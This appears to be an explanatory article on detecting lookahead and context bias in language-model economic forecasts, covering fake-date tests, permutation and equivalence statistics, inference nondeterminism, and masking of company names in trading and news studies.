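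### Why the meaning of test II depends on test I

A mismatch in test II can come from either bias. In an invented example, two models forecast 4% on average from the three statistics alone. The obedient model raises its forecast to 5% when it may use its knowledge of the recent rate rises. The disobedient model forecasts 5% whenever the current date is May 2005, because it remembers what the Fed did next, but neither model can remember anything about 2031.

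| Model | Test I, real date | Test I, fake date | Test II, real date | Test II, fake date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 4% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Disobedient | 5% | 4% | 5% | 4% |

The models give identical forecasts in test II, and only test I distinguishes them, which is why Eliseev and Seleznev run it first.

If the model passes test I, the researcher has some reason to accept A1. She then maintains A1 in test II and tests only A2′, as in Proposition 2, so a mismatch points to context bias. If the model fails test I, she can no longer take A1 for granted. She then tests A1 and A2′ together, with no maintained assumptions, as in Proposition 2′, and a mismatch shows only that at least one of the two is false. The two propositions use the same mathematics and differ only in interpretation.

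| Test I | Test II | Tested in test II | Maintained in test II | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | A2′ | A1 | Neither test gives a sign of bias |
| Match | Mismatch | A2′ | A1 | Evidence of context bias |
| Mismatch | Match | A1 and A2′ | None | Test I gives evidence of lookahead bias, and test II adds none |
| Mismatch | Mismatch | A1 and A2′ | None | Test I gives evidence of lookahead bias, and test II gives evidence of at least one of the two biases |

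Even if a model passes test I, maintaining A1 in test II involves a further step. Test I checks whether the model ignores knowledge from after a cutoff three years in the past, while test II requires the model to ignore everything after the current date, and a model might be able to do only one of these.

Test II is still worth running after a model fails test I, because the model may have misunderstood the unusual prompt. Told that today is 15 May 2005 and that its knowledge must stop in May 2002, it might treat today's date as the cutoff. It would then use the rate rises of 2004 and fail test I without remembering anything about 2006. In test II, the real-date prompt avoids this problem because the current date and the cutoff coincide. Eliseev and Seleznev consider the whole test free of it, but the fake-date prompt gives a current date of February 2030 and a cutoff of May 2005. A model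 that mistook the current date for the cutoff could use everything it knew in its fake-date forecasts, and those forecasts might cause the mismatch in test II.

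## How large must a difference be to count as a failure?

The fake date tests require two forecast distributions to match exactly if the tests' assumptions hold. A researcher has only samples from those distributions, so she has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce, and then decide whether a larger gap matters.

### The same prompt gives different answers

One forecast for each date is not enough to test for a difference, because two answers can differ by chance even when the change to the prompt has no effect (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*).

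A model's responses to the same prompt often vary even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

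The cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order. When the company fixed the order, all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate speed test, its method took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a faster version with an average slowdown of about 34%.

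Rounding also shifts token probabilities at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A researcher can guard against this by alternating the real-date and fake-date prompts, so that a busy server affects both alike.

Even a repeatable answer would be a poor basis for the test. Suppose a model chooses between 5.0% and 4.75%, and gives 5.0% a probability of 51% with one date in the prompt and 49% with the other. Its answers at temperature zero will differ, although the two distributions are almost the same. If the probabilities are 95% and 55% instead, both answers will be 5.0% despite the large difference between the distributions.

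A model that gives consistent answers across runs may also still change them when the wording changes. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, asked three models to pick genes from a fixed table of statistics, and ran each prompt ten times. The answers to any one prompt hardly varied. But when Riasat asked Google's Gemini 3 for twenty genes in two slightly different wordings, the lists had only about three genes in common. One wording put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect, so the change was somewhat relevant to the task.

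### Could chance have produced the gap?

Eliseev and Seleznev compare their samples with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, the largest gap between the samples' cumulative curves. In an invented example, 80 of 100 real-date forecasts are at or below 3%, but only 45 of 100 fake-date forecasts are. The gap at 3% is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. If the gap is no larger at any other value, D is 0.35.

A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a gap that large. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, trace the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher. In 1935 he described a colleague who claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. In his example, Fisher prepares four cups each way and serves them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so someone only guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of getting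 them all right.

If the date makes no difference, the labels "real" and "fake" are just as arbitrary as the guesser's. The researcher can therefore shuffle them:

1. She calculates D for the actual samples, which gives 0.35.
2. She puts all 200 forecasts into one pool and ignores their labels.
3. She divides the pool at random into two groups of 100 and calculates D again.
4. She repeats step 3 many times. Eliseev and Seleznev used 10,000 shuffles.
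5. She counts the shuffles in which D was at least 0.35, adds one to the count and one to the number of shuffles, and divides the first by the second. The result is the p-value.

The added one counts the original arrangement, which is also a possible shuffle. In this example, a gap of 0.35 would occur in at most about one shuffle in 100,000, so 10,000 shuffles would probably contain none, and the p-value would then be 1/10,001, or about 0.0001.

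Researchers usually reject the claim that two distributions are equal when the p-value is 0.05 or less. If the distributions are equal, this happens at most 5% of the time. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that this guarantee holds for samples of any size and distributions of any shape, which is useful because interest rate forecasts cluster on quarter points. The guarantee applies to tests of whether the whole distributions are equal, but a researcher who shuffles labels to compare only the means can get far more false alarms if the samples differ in both size and spread. Using samples of equal size removes this problem, at least when the samples are large.

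Rauba and colleagues use a program to score how similar in meaning each pair of written answers is, then apply the same shuffling. They put a health question to OpenAI's GPT-4 and added instructions such as "Act as doctor". None of the four medical roles they tried changed the answers significantly, but asking the model to act as a comedian did.

### Too few forecasts or too many

The test rejects at the 5% level when D exceeds roughly 1.36 × √(2/n), where n is the number of forecasts from each prompt.

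| Forecasts per prompt | Approximate threshold for D |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |

These figures are a little too high when many forecasts are tied, but a permutation test allows for ties automatically because it shuffles the forecasts themselves.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Suppose the true share of forecasts at or below 3% is 80% under one prompt and 45% under another. With ten forecasts per prompt, a typical result would be eight and four, a gap of 0.4, and the test would usually miss this large difference. With 100 forecasts per prompt, the test would detect it about 99% of the time, but would still usually miss a difference between 60% and 50%.

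With 10,000 forecasts per prompt, a model would fail the test if 52% of its real-date forecasts and 50% of its fake-date forecasts were at or below 3%. If the extra 2% of forecasts had moved from 3.25% to 3.0%, the average forecast would have changed by only 0.005 percentage points. As Ritzwoller and colleagues explain, a test based on D will detect any difference between two distributions if the samples are large enough. No real model is likely to treat two dates exactly the same way, so a researcher who collects enough forecasts can make almost any model fail.

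### Eighty dates, eighty chances of a false alarm

A backtest covers many dates, and each date is tested separately. If a researcher tests 80 dates at the 5% level, she should expect four false alarms from a model with no bias. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98%.

Pooling all the forecasts into one large test would not solve the problem. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that treating repeated answers to the same question as independent evidence gives unreliable p-values. At temperature zero, for example, ten runs of a 30-question exam might produce the same 30 answers each time, and a test that ignored the repetition would count them as 300 independent answers. Similarly, a hundred forecasts for May 2005 show a lot about how the model responds to that prompt but little about how it responds to other dates.

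The Bonferroni correction keeps the tests separate and multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, so for 80 dates the corrected value cannot be below 80 × 0.0001 = 0.008. Eliseev and Seleznev found no corrected value higher than this for any combination of model and variable. The 0.008 reflects the number of shuffles more than the strength of the evidence, so they ran a million shuffles on the forecasts based on statistics from November 2008, which lowered it to 80 × 0.000001 = 0.00008. One date was enough because the correction uses only the smallest p-value. The extra shuffles required no new forecasts.

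This correction covers the 80 dates for one model and one variable. Eliseev and Seleznev tested nine such combinations, or 720 comparisons. Multiplying by 720 would still give only 0.00072.

A corrected p-value below 0.05 is evidence that the distributions differ on at least one date, but a single bad date out of 80 can produce it. To identify which dates differ, the researcher can compare each date's p-value with 0.05/80, or 0.000625. This stricter threshold reduces the power of each test. By a formula from Rauba and colleagues, keeping 80% power when going from one test to 80 requires about 2.3 times as many forecasts per prompt.

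### How far did the forecasts move?

Neither D nor the p-value measures how far apart the forecasts are in percentage points. Suppose 80 real-date forecasts are 3% and the other 20 are 3.25%, while 45 fake-date forecasts are 3% and the other 55 are 3.25%. D is then 0.35. If the higher forecasts were all 5% instead of 3.25%, D would still be 0.35, but the disagreement would be eight times as large.

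The Wasserstein distance measures the smallest average distance that the forecasts in one sample would have to move to match the other. For two samples of equal size, the researcher sorts each from lowest to highest, pairs the forecasts in order and averages the absolute differences. In the example, 35 of the 100 forecasts have to move, so the distance is 0.35 × 0.25, or about 0.09 points, in the first case and 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 points in the second.

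The difference between the means cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance, but it can be much smaller. In the earlier example of a constant 3% forecast and an even split between 2% and 4%, the means are equal but the distance is one percentage point. Eliseev and Seleznev also ran their permutation tests with this distance in place of D, and the results did not differ qualitatively.

Chance alone will usually make the distance larger than zero, so it needs a baseline. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of a prompt change with that of harmless rewordings that alter a similar share of the tokens. If changing the date moves the forecasts by 0.35 points and a typical paraphrase moves them by 0.3, there is little reason to think the date is special. Eliseev and Seleznev similarly compare the distance between real-date and fake-date forecasts with the distance between forecasts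 for two future dates.

### Fixing a tolerance in advance

A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference between two distributions, not that they are the same. *LANTERN* (2026) nevertheless draws the stronger conclusion. It compares the word frequencies in a set of exam questions before and after changes to the questions, obtains a Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value of 0.975, and concludes that both versions follow the same distribution.

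An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a tolerance, Δ, which is the largest difference she is willing to ignore. She then assumes that the true difference is at least that large and looks for evidence against this. The usual method for means, called two one-sided tests, has to reject both of these hypotheses:

mean difference ≤ −Δ
mean difference ≥ +Δ

At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. In the invented results below, the forecasts from each prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The tolerance, Δ, is 0.25 points, the usual size of a Federal Reserve rate change.

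| Forecasts per prompt | Difference in means | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.13 to 0.33 | No difference detected | Equivalence not shown |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Difference detected | Equivalent within 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.47 | Difference detected | Equivalence not shown |

With ten forecasts per prompt, the researcher can't draw either conclusion. With a hundred, a difference of 0.10 is real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models' scores on English and Korean puzzles, reports a similar result for four models, whose scores differed significantly between the languages but by no more than 4.8 percentage points, well within a tolerance of 10.

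The largest of those differences could not have passed with a tolerance of 3 points. The researcher should fix the tolerance before she sees the results, because otherwise she can choose whichever one gives the verdict she wants. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its tolerance at 5 percentage points in advance because the gaps between its better and worse groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for 3 and 7. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) compared language models with human annotators and set the tolerance at a fraction of the variation among the humans. For inflation forecasts, a researcher could base the tolerance on the disagreement among professional forecasters.

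The best way to set the tolerance for a backtest is to consider the decision that depends on it. Suppose the backtest is used to rank two models, and one's average absolute error is 0.3 points lower than the other's. If the average Wasserstein distance between real-date and fake-date forecasts is below 0.1 points for both models, scoring the fake-date forecasts against the same outcomes would change each model's average error by less than 0.1 points. The gap between the models would change by less than 0.2 points, so their ranking would stay the same. A tolerance of 0.1 points would then be reasonable, but 0.5 would be too large because differences of that size could reverse the ranking.

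### Refusals and unreadable answers

Eliseev and Seleznev found that models, especially Qwen3 Instruct, sometimes objected that they had too little data and answered "0.0" or "N/A" instead of giving a usable forecast. The researchers kept these answers because there were few of them.

Recording refusals as zeros can create a failure by itself. Suppose all 100 real-date forecasts are 3%, while 80 fake-date forecasts are 3% and the model refuses the other 20 fake-date prompts. If the researcher's program records the refusals as zeros, D is 0.20, just above the approximate threshold, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.6 points, even though every forecast the model made was 3%. She can't delete all the zeros, because zero was the correct lower bound for the Fed's interest rate for years after the 2008 crisis. She has to read the explanation to tell a forecast of zero from a refusal.

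In one of Eliseev and Seleznev's comparisons between two future dates, refusals accounted for most of the gap in Qwen3's inflation forecasts, and removing them greatly reduced the Wasserstein distance. But dropping refusals without reporting them would hide that the model refuses more often under one date than the other, which is also a response to the date. It could also distort the remaining forecasts if the model tends to refuse when it would otherwise have made an unusual forecast.

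It is better to record refusals and unreadable answers as missing, compare how often they occur under each date, and then compare the numerical forecasts separately. Riasat likewise measures the validity of answers separately from their consistency. In that experiment, every run of one prompt on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 returned 20 gene names that were not in the table, so repeating the prompt would not have exposed the error.

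## What did the fake date tests find?

Eliseev and Seleznev ran both tests on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed both tests for the Fed's interest rate, inflation and growth. When the experiments began, the models were in the top ten of Chatbot Arena and among the best whose weights anyone could download. The three models made 144,000 forecasts in each test for the eighty dates from May 2005 to February 2025.

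### How widespread were the differences?

A model can fail on a variable because of a single date, but the p-values that Eliseev and Seleznev publish for test II show differences on many dates, not just a few extreme ones. The table below counts the dates, out of eighty, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.05 or less.

| Model | Interest rate | Inflation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 66 | 64 | 68 |
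| Qwen3 | 69 | 71 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 68 | 75 | 69 |

In total, 625 of the 720 comparisons reach that level, or 87%. If changing the date had no effect, chance would produce about 36.

Some of the matches are uninformative. On eight dates, four in 2009 and four from May 2020 to February 2021, the p-value is 1.000 for both Kimi's and Qwen3's interest rate forecasts. The Fed's rate was already zero and the economy was weak, so the models probably forecast zero almost every time under either date. Zero was also the correct answer in all eight cases, so a model that remembered the outcome would have given the same forecasts as one that did not.

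In test I, the gaps between real-date and fake-date forecasts were especially wide around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Interest rate forecasts also differed widely in 2010–2012, after growth and inflation turned positive again. The real-date forecasts nearly always stayed close to zero, while the fake-date forecasts were often higher. The Fed kept its rate at zero until December 2015, so the real-date forecasts were more accurate.

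A smaller gap appeared in 2015, when inflation fell and the fake-date growth forecasts fell with it. A forecaster at the time would have known that cheap oil was holding prices down. The three statistics in the prompt are not enough to distinguish cheap oil from weak demand.

### November 2008: recession or inflation?

On 15 November 2008 the interest rate was 1.0%, the latest growth figure was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. Low growth is a reason to cut the rate, and high inflation is a reason to raise it. With the real date in the prompt, the models usually interpreted these figures as the start of a recession. With the fake date, they gave more weight to inflation. For all three variables, every model's real-date forecasts were lower than its fake-date forecasts.

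Eliseev and Seleznev print one answer from each model under each date. The table shows these answers for the interest rate in November 2008, along with growth forecasts from May 2021. They all come from test I, and none is an average.

| Model | Interest rate, November 2008: real date | Interest rate, November 2008: fake date | Growth, May 2021: real date | Growth, May 2021: fake date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
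| Kimi-K2 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | −0.8% |

Kimi violated the cutoff instruction most clearly. The instruction ruled out knowledge from after 15 November 2005, but Kimi's real-date answer mentioned a 40% fall in share prices from their 2007 peaks, badly impaired credit markets and rising unemployment. None of this was in the prompt, but it was public knowledge in November 2008, so an ordinary backtest would have allowed the model to use it. The answer shows that Kimi didn't follow the instruction, but not that it recalled what the Fed did next.

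Qwen3 named the financial crisis and the collapse of Lehman Brothers as events it was not allowed to consider. After arguing both sides at length, it predicted a cut to 0.5%. It reasoned partly that such a low rate alongside 3.7% inflation meant the Fed must already be cutting. The fake-date prompt contained the same rate and inflation figures, but there Qwen3 predicted a rise to 3.0%.

DeepSeek's real-date answer mentioned no events. Its stated reasons were that the risk of a severe contraction outweighed inflation and that the Fed could cut "even to unprecedented levels". Given the same statistics under the fake date, DeepSeek predicted a rise to 2.5%, on the grounds that a 1.0% rate was inappropriate for an economy with such high inflation. The date therefore influenced the forecast, although the real-date explanation did not mention this. Anyone reading only the real-date answer would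 probably find it sensible and see no sign of knowledge the model wasn't supposed to use.

### May 2021: recovery from the pandemic

The statistics for 15 May 2021 were similar, with an interest rate of zero, growth of 0.4% and inflation of 4.2%. This time, the models forecast higher growth with the real date than with the fake one. With the real date, they assumed the economy was recovering from COVID-19, although test I ruled out knowledge from after May 2018. Kimi's answers often stated this assumption directly. Qwen3 more often listed the pandemic and the government's stimulus as information it could not use, but its printed answer still predicted a rebound. With the fake date, the models described the same figures as stagflation (high inflation with little growth).

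In test II, the cutoff moves to May 2021 and the models may use what they know about the pandemic. All three mentioned it when the prompt gave the real date, but not when it gave the fake one. Context bias would produce this pattern. Eliseev and Seleznev again print one answer for each condition.

| Model | Interest rate: real / fake date | Inflation: real / fake date | Growth: real / fake date |
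|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 0.25% / 2.0% | 3.1% / 3.2% | 6.0% / 1.2% |
| Qwen3 | 0.0% / 2.0% | 3.8% / 3.6% | 4.8% / 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.25% / 2.5% | 2.5% / 3.1% | 4.5% / −0.5% |

These real-date answers look more like opinions from May 2021 than memories of what followed. Qwen3's explanation repeated the Fed's view at the time, that high inflation would be temporary. A year later, inflation was above 8% and the lower bound of the Fed's rate was 0.75%. Other answers among the hundred may have been closer to the outcome.

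### August 2008: a fall in oil prices that had barely begun

The clearest example of a model using future information is Qwen3's forecast from August 2008, which cited the sharp drop in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. This answer comes from test II, where the real date and the cutoff are the same, so confusion between the two cannot explain it.

Inflation was 5.5% at the time. Qwen3 predicted that it would fall to 2.1% by July 2009, with deflation unlikely. Prices actually fell by about 2% over that year. Information about the oil price moved the forecast in the right direction but left it about four percentage points too high. A researcher therefore cannot rule out lookahead bias just because a model's forecasts are wrong, and this also applies to the inflation forecasts from May 2021.

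### What did the explanations show?

To find out why the forecasts differed, Eliseev and Seleznev read a random sample of 720 answers from test I for November 2008 and May 2021, with 20 real-date and 20 fake-date answers from each model for each variable. Few of the answers referred directly to anything that happened after the forecast date. The forbidden knowledge that the models openly used came mostly from the three years between the cutoff and the forecast date.

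The fake-date answers rarely mentioned anything from after the cutoff. Eliseev and Seleznev also searched the fake-date answers from both tests for the strings "pandem" and "covid". When the statistics came from before May 2020, the strings hardly ever appeared, and nearly all the exceptions were statements that the model could not use information about the pandemic. This is some evidence that the models followed the instruction better under the fake date. If so, the fake-date forecasts might themselves be useful for measuring accuracy, but Eliseev and Seleznev leave that question to further research.

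The reading covered only two dates, which the researchers chose because the gaps there were large, so the explanations may not be typical. A model can also use knowledge without mentioning it, particularly when the prompt forbids using it. The sample is good evidence that the models broke the cutoff instruction in test I, but much weaker evidence of how often they used knowledge of the outcome.

### Does the date alone change the forecasts?

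Test I relies on assumption A2, that the current date itself does not affect an obedient model's forecasts. To check A2 without the influence of forbidden knowledge, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff at 15 August 2025, close enough to the models' release that the models had no later knowledge to use. They then paired the same statistics with quarterly current dates from August 2025 to November 2035 and compared each forecast distribution with the one for February 2030.

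They repeated this with five sets of statistics:

- November 2008, when the real-date and fake-date forecasts differed greatly
- August 2013, which they picked at random
- May 2020, at the start of the pandemic
- August 2021, when the growth figure reflected a comparison with the depressed economy of a year earlier
- February 2025, the last date in the sample

If A2 held exactly, no more than about 5% of the p-values should be 0.05 or less. The table below gives the actual shares for dates from August 2028, which are at least three years after the cutoff. It also gives the share in test II for the same five sets of statistics.

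| Model | Two future dates | Real and fake dates (test II) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28% | 93% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 87% |

A2 is clearly not exactly true. The shares in the first column may be somewhat misleading, because every comparison in a series uses the same forecasts for February 2030, so one unusual sample could lower many p-values at once. Even so, changing one future date to another had a detectable effect much less often than changing a real date to a fake one. Eliseev and Seleznev conclude that A2 holds approximately, and well enough for test I in practice.

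They then looked more closely at the worst cases. There were 45 series of p-values, one for each combination of model, variable and set of statistics. They selected the series in which at least 10% of the p-values from August 2028 onwards were 0.001 or lower. Three of these were for DeepSeek, seven for Qwen3 and none for Kimi. For each of the ten, they found the two future dates whose forecasts were furthest apart by Wasserstein distance, and compared that distance with the one between the real-date and fake-date forecasts.

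| Model | Variable and statistics | Effect of changing a future date |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Interest rate, November 2008 and August 2021; growth, November 2008 | Much smaller than the real–fake gap |
| Qwen3 | Growth, November 2008 and May 2020; inflation, August 2021 | Smaller than the real–fake gap |
| Qwen3 | Growth, August 2013 and August 2021 | Strongly seasonal |
| Qwen3 | Growth and inflation, February 2025 | About as large as the real–fake gap |

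In the two cases from February 2025, a reaction to the date itself could explain the whole difference between the real-date and fake-date forecasts. The comparison is strict because it sets the largest of many differences between forecasts made with future dates against a single real–fake difference. Even so, the real–fake difference was larger in most of the other cases.

### Seasonality in Qwen3's growth forecasts

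Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month in the prompt. With the statistics from August 2013, its forecasts for February 2030 differed significantly (at the 5% level) from those for February of another year in only two of nine comparisons, but they did so in 31 of the 32 comparisons with a date in May, August or November. The growth figures compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which should remove most of the seasonal pattern, so there is no obvious economic reason for the month to matter.

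The effect matters because the fake date was always in February, while three quarters of the real dates were in other months. For those sixty dates, Qwen3 could have failed because of the month alone. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore reran the growth test with fake dates that kept the real month and changed the year to 2030, so May 2005 became May 2030. The forecasts still differed significantly, so seasonality adds to Qwen3's failure but does not fully explain it.

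### How much of the failure can date sensitivity explain?

A reaction to the date itself probably explains some of the smaller gaps, particularly in Qwen3's growth forecasts, but it is a poor explanation for the largest ones. For November 2008, for example, every model's printed fake-date answer was 2.5 percentage points above its real-date answer, and the explanations under the two dates described different economic conditions.

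The check of A2 has an important gap. It compares future dates with each other, but only up to about ten years after the cutoff, while the fake date in test I can be almost 28 years after it. A model that relied less on older knowledge might therefore show little effect in the check and a larger one in the test. Researchers cannot fix this by repeating the check with a cutoff of 2002, because the models have knowledge from after 2002, and any difference could come from using it. Eliseev and Seleznev recommend running the check again for every new prompt and model.

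The most recent dates also show that a mismatch can occur without memory of the outcome. Forecasts based on statistics from November 2024 or February 2025 concern periods after the models' release, so the models cannot have memorized the figures they were forecasting. Yet 16 of the 18 comparisons in test II have p-values of 0.05 or less. The training data may have covered the first few months after the forecast date or the circumstances at the time, or the models may have responded to the date itself.

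### Do newer models behave differently?

All three models date from 2025, and none is a reasoning model, meaning one that produces a long chain of working before it answers. Eliseev and Seleznev left reasoning models out to save time, although the tests would work on them unchanged. Nobody appears to have published an exact rerun on newer models. The closest later test is in Jia's *HindsightBench* (2026), which studied fifteen models, including six from 2026.

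Jia gave each model a monthly summary of the American economy and asked for eight predictions about the direction of the market. Some prompts included the date, and others left out the date and anything that might reveal it. Jia then measured how much more often the models predicted a fall in 11 crisis months, such as those of late 2008, than in 36 calm months. The economic figures stay the same, so if adding the date widens this gap, the models are using something they associate with the date.

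Adding the date widened the gap in all six models from 2026. The increase was 21.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 32.6 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33.2 for Kimi-K2.6, a successor to the Kimi model that failed the fake date tests. Kimi-K2.6 ran with its reasoning switched on, so reasoning did not remove the effect in that model. Jia also labelled the figures with a false date five and a half years from the true one. The predictions tended to follow the false date. They were more pessimistic when figures from other periods were labelled with the date of a crisis.

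Adding the date changed the share of pessimistic predictions by no more than about 7 percentage points in any of the six models when the month fell after the model's training data ended. This supports the view that the date matters mainly because of what a model learned about the period in training.

Adding the date had a clear effect in four of the five models from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. The exception from 2025 was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, much smaller than the 235-billion-weight version that failed the fake date tests. The date's estimated effect on this model was 6.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to 24, so a moderate effect is still possible.

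Jia's results do not establish that the newer models would fail the fake date tests, because they concern the direction of markets instead of numerical forecasts and use past dates instead of distant future ones. Jia's results also depended on how the software ran the model. Running the same weights of one Qwen3.6 model at a higher numerical precision reduced the effect of adding the date from 19.3 points to 5.6, which was no longer clearly different from zero, but the effect of the false date remained. Eliseev and Seleznev accessed their models through an intermediary called BotHub, so anyone repeating their tests should record the provider and numerical precision as well as the model's name.

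## Do forecasts change when names or wording change?

The fake date tests change the date in a prompt, but a researcher can also change the name of a company or the wording of a question. Changing the name, like changing the date, can help test for lookahead bias, because a model may have trained on text about what later happened to the company. Rewording the question is less useful for this purpose, because both versions describe the same event and a model that has memorized the outcome can use it to answer either one. If the model's forecasts differ, the wording has affected them, but this is little evidence of lookahead bias.

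### Trading shares without their names

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested masking, which replaces names, dates or other identifying details with neutral labels. They built a trading simulation called KTD-FIN, in which a model starts with a million yuan and decides each day which shares to buy and sell from the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. The simulation supplies prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, but no news or company accounts, so if the model mentions a company's products or industry, it must have learned about them in training.

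The simulation has four masking levels.

| Level | Company | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real stock code | Real date |
| Stock-blind | Label such as "asset_0006" | Real date |
| Date-blind | Real stock code | Day number |
| Blinded | Label such as "asset_0006" | Day number |

When the model looks something up, the software translates the label into the real stock code, fetches the data and changes the code back to the label. Under full masking, the model therefore never receives the real code, but it receives the same percentages and rankings as it would without masking.

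Zhu and colleagues tested all the masking levels on only one model, Step-3.5-Flash from the Chinese company StepFun, in ten periods of about two months each. They also varied how much information the model received. The table gives the model's median returns.

| Information available | Real names and dates | Names and dates masked |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for looking up market data ("open research") | −2.11% | −1.83% |
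| A prepared table of figures for a few shares | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| A list of stock codes and the state of the account | −0.16% | 0.00% |

Masking company names hardly changed the returns, but it changed the model's stated reasons. With real names, its reasons for buying shares included that Kweichow Moutai was a "liquor leader" and that Yangtze Power was a utility that should hold up in a weak market. With masked names, its stated reasons covered only recent returns, volatility and losses.

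In another check, a model recommended buying more of a share it called a "defensive blue-chip", but declined to trade in all 25 cases when the researchers masked the stock codes. Similarly, the masked model in the last row of the table held cash, which was sensible because arbitrary labels contain no information about the shares. The model did trade under full masking when it had market data, so the refusals show that familiar names were enough to make it trade, but not that it needed them.

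Very different portfolios can have similar returns, especially over two months in which most shares move with the market. A researcher who compared only the open-research returns might therefore miss the effect of the names. The median return leaves out most of what changed here, so comparing which shares the model bought and how often it traded would be a more sensitive test.

The two intermediate levels of masking suggest that the company's name mattered more than the date. With only the date masked, the model still wrote about the "rare-earth sector". With only the name masked, it made vague remarks about "valuation", although it had no data on valuations. This is only suggestive, since few explanations were printed, but it is plausible. Every prompt in the fake date tests concerned the American economy, so the date distinguished one set of circumstances from another. In a stock market,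 the company's name largely distinguishes them.

Masking also doesn't make a portfolio's return a measure of skill. Zhu and colleagues ran ten models under full masking from January 2024 to April 2026 and split each model's return into three parts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 36.9% on average. The general rise in the market contributed 40.0 points and a preference for types of share that did well added 11.8, while its choice of individual shares subtracted 14.9. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model whose choice of shares raised its return, by 0.2 points.

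### Can a model identify the company anyway?

Masking the company and date is useful only if the model can't work them out from the remaining data. To check this, Zhu and colleagues showed ten models what the masked trader saw, for 200 combinations of share and date. Each model made five guesses at the company and one at the date. The best model had the right company among its guesses in 10.2% of cases. Five random guesses among 300 companies would include the right one about 1.7% of the time, so the masked data did contain some clues to the company's identity. But no model got both the company and the date (to within seven trading days) in more than 1.5% of cases.

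Masking worked much less well for news. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) studied decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The models received news about large American companies in the S&P 500, with names, stock codes, people, dates and any mention of price moves removed. For 400 of these masked summaries, each model was asked to pick the company from four of similar size in the same industry.

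The commercial models picked the right company out of four in 62% to 74% of cases. The baseline was 28%, slightly better than chance, which is what a guesser would score knowing only how much news each company usually receives. The same guesser would have scored 36% if the wrong answers had been drawn at random, but Dehkordi and colleagues chose wrong answers with similar amounts of news. Laya, an open-weights model, scored only 32%, so how well a mask works also depends on the model.

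The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, because choosing from four companies is much easier than naming one out of 300. The kind of data also matters, because many shares have at some point risen 27% in twenty days, whereas a particular drug approval or number of shops may point to a single company. Removing every name from a news article may therefore do very little to hide which company it describes.

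A model can recognise a company without remembering what happened to its shares. Dehkordi and colleagues found that restoring the names did not improve the forecasts of the model that had recognised the most companies. This is weak evidence that memory played no part, because the model could already identify many of the companies without their names. In any test that compares masked and unmasked prompts, a model that can identify what was masked may give matching forecasts even though it remembers the outcomes, so researchers should test recognition as well.

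### What else does a mask remove?

As with Kodak, hiding a company's name removes the model's legitimate background knowledge, such as the fact that Kweichow Moutai makes liquor, along with any memory of what the company's shares did next.

Suppose a model correctly predicts the direction of share prices 62% of the time when given real company names and 56% of the time when the names are masked. The six-point drop might occur because masking keeps the model from recalling the outcomes, because it keeps the model from using background knowledge about the companies, or both. The masked score may also underestimate future performance, because anyone using the model to choose shares next year will give it the company names.

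A researcher can restore some of the background in neutral terms. Dehkordi and colleagues' summaries include the company's industry, size and recent performance, and whether an earnings report is due. But every added detail makes the company easier to recognise. It would be sensible to measure both accuracy and recognition at several levels of detail, and to look for a level that gives the model useful background without letting it identify the company.

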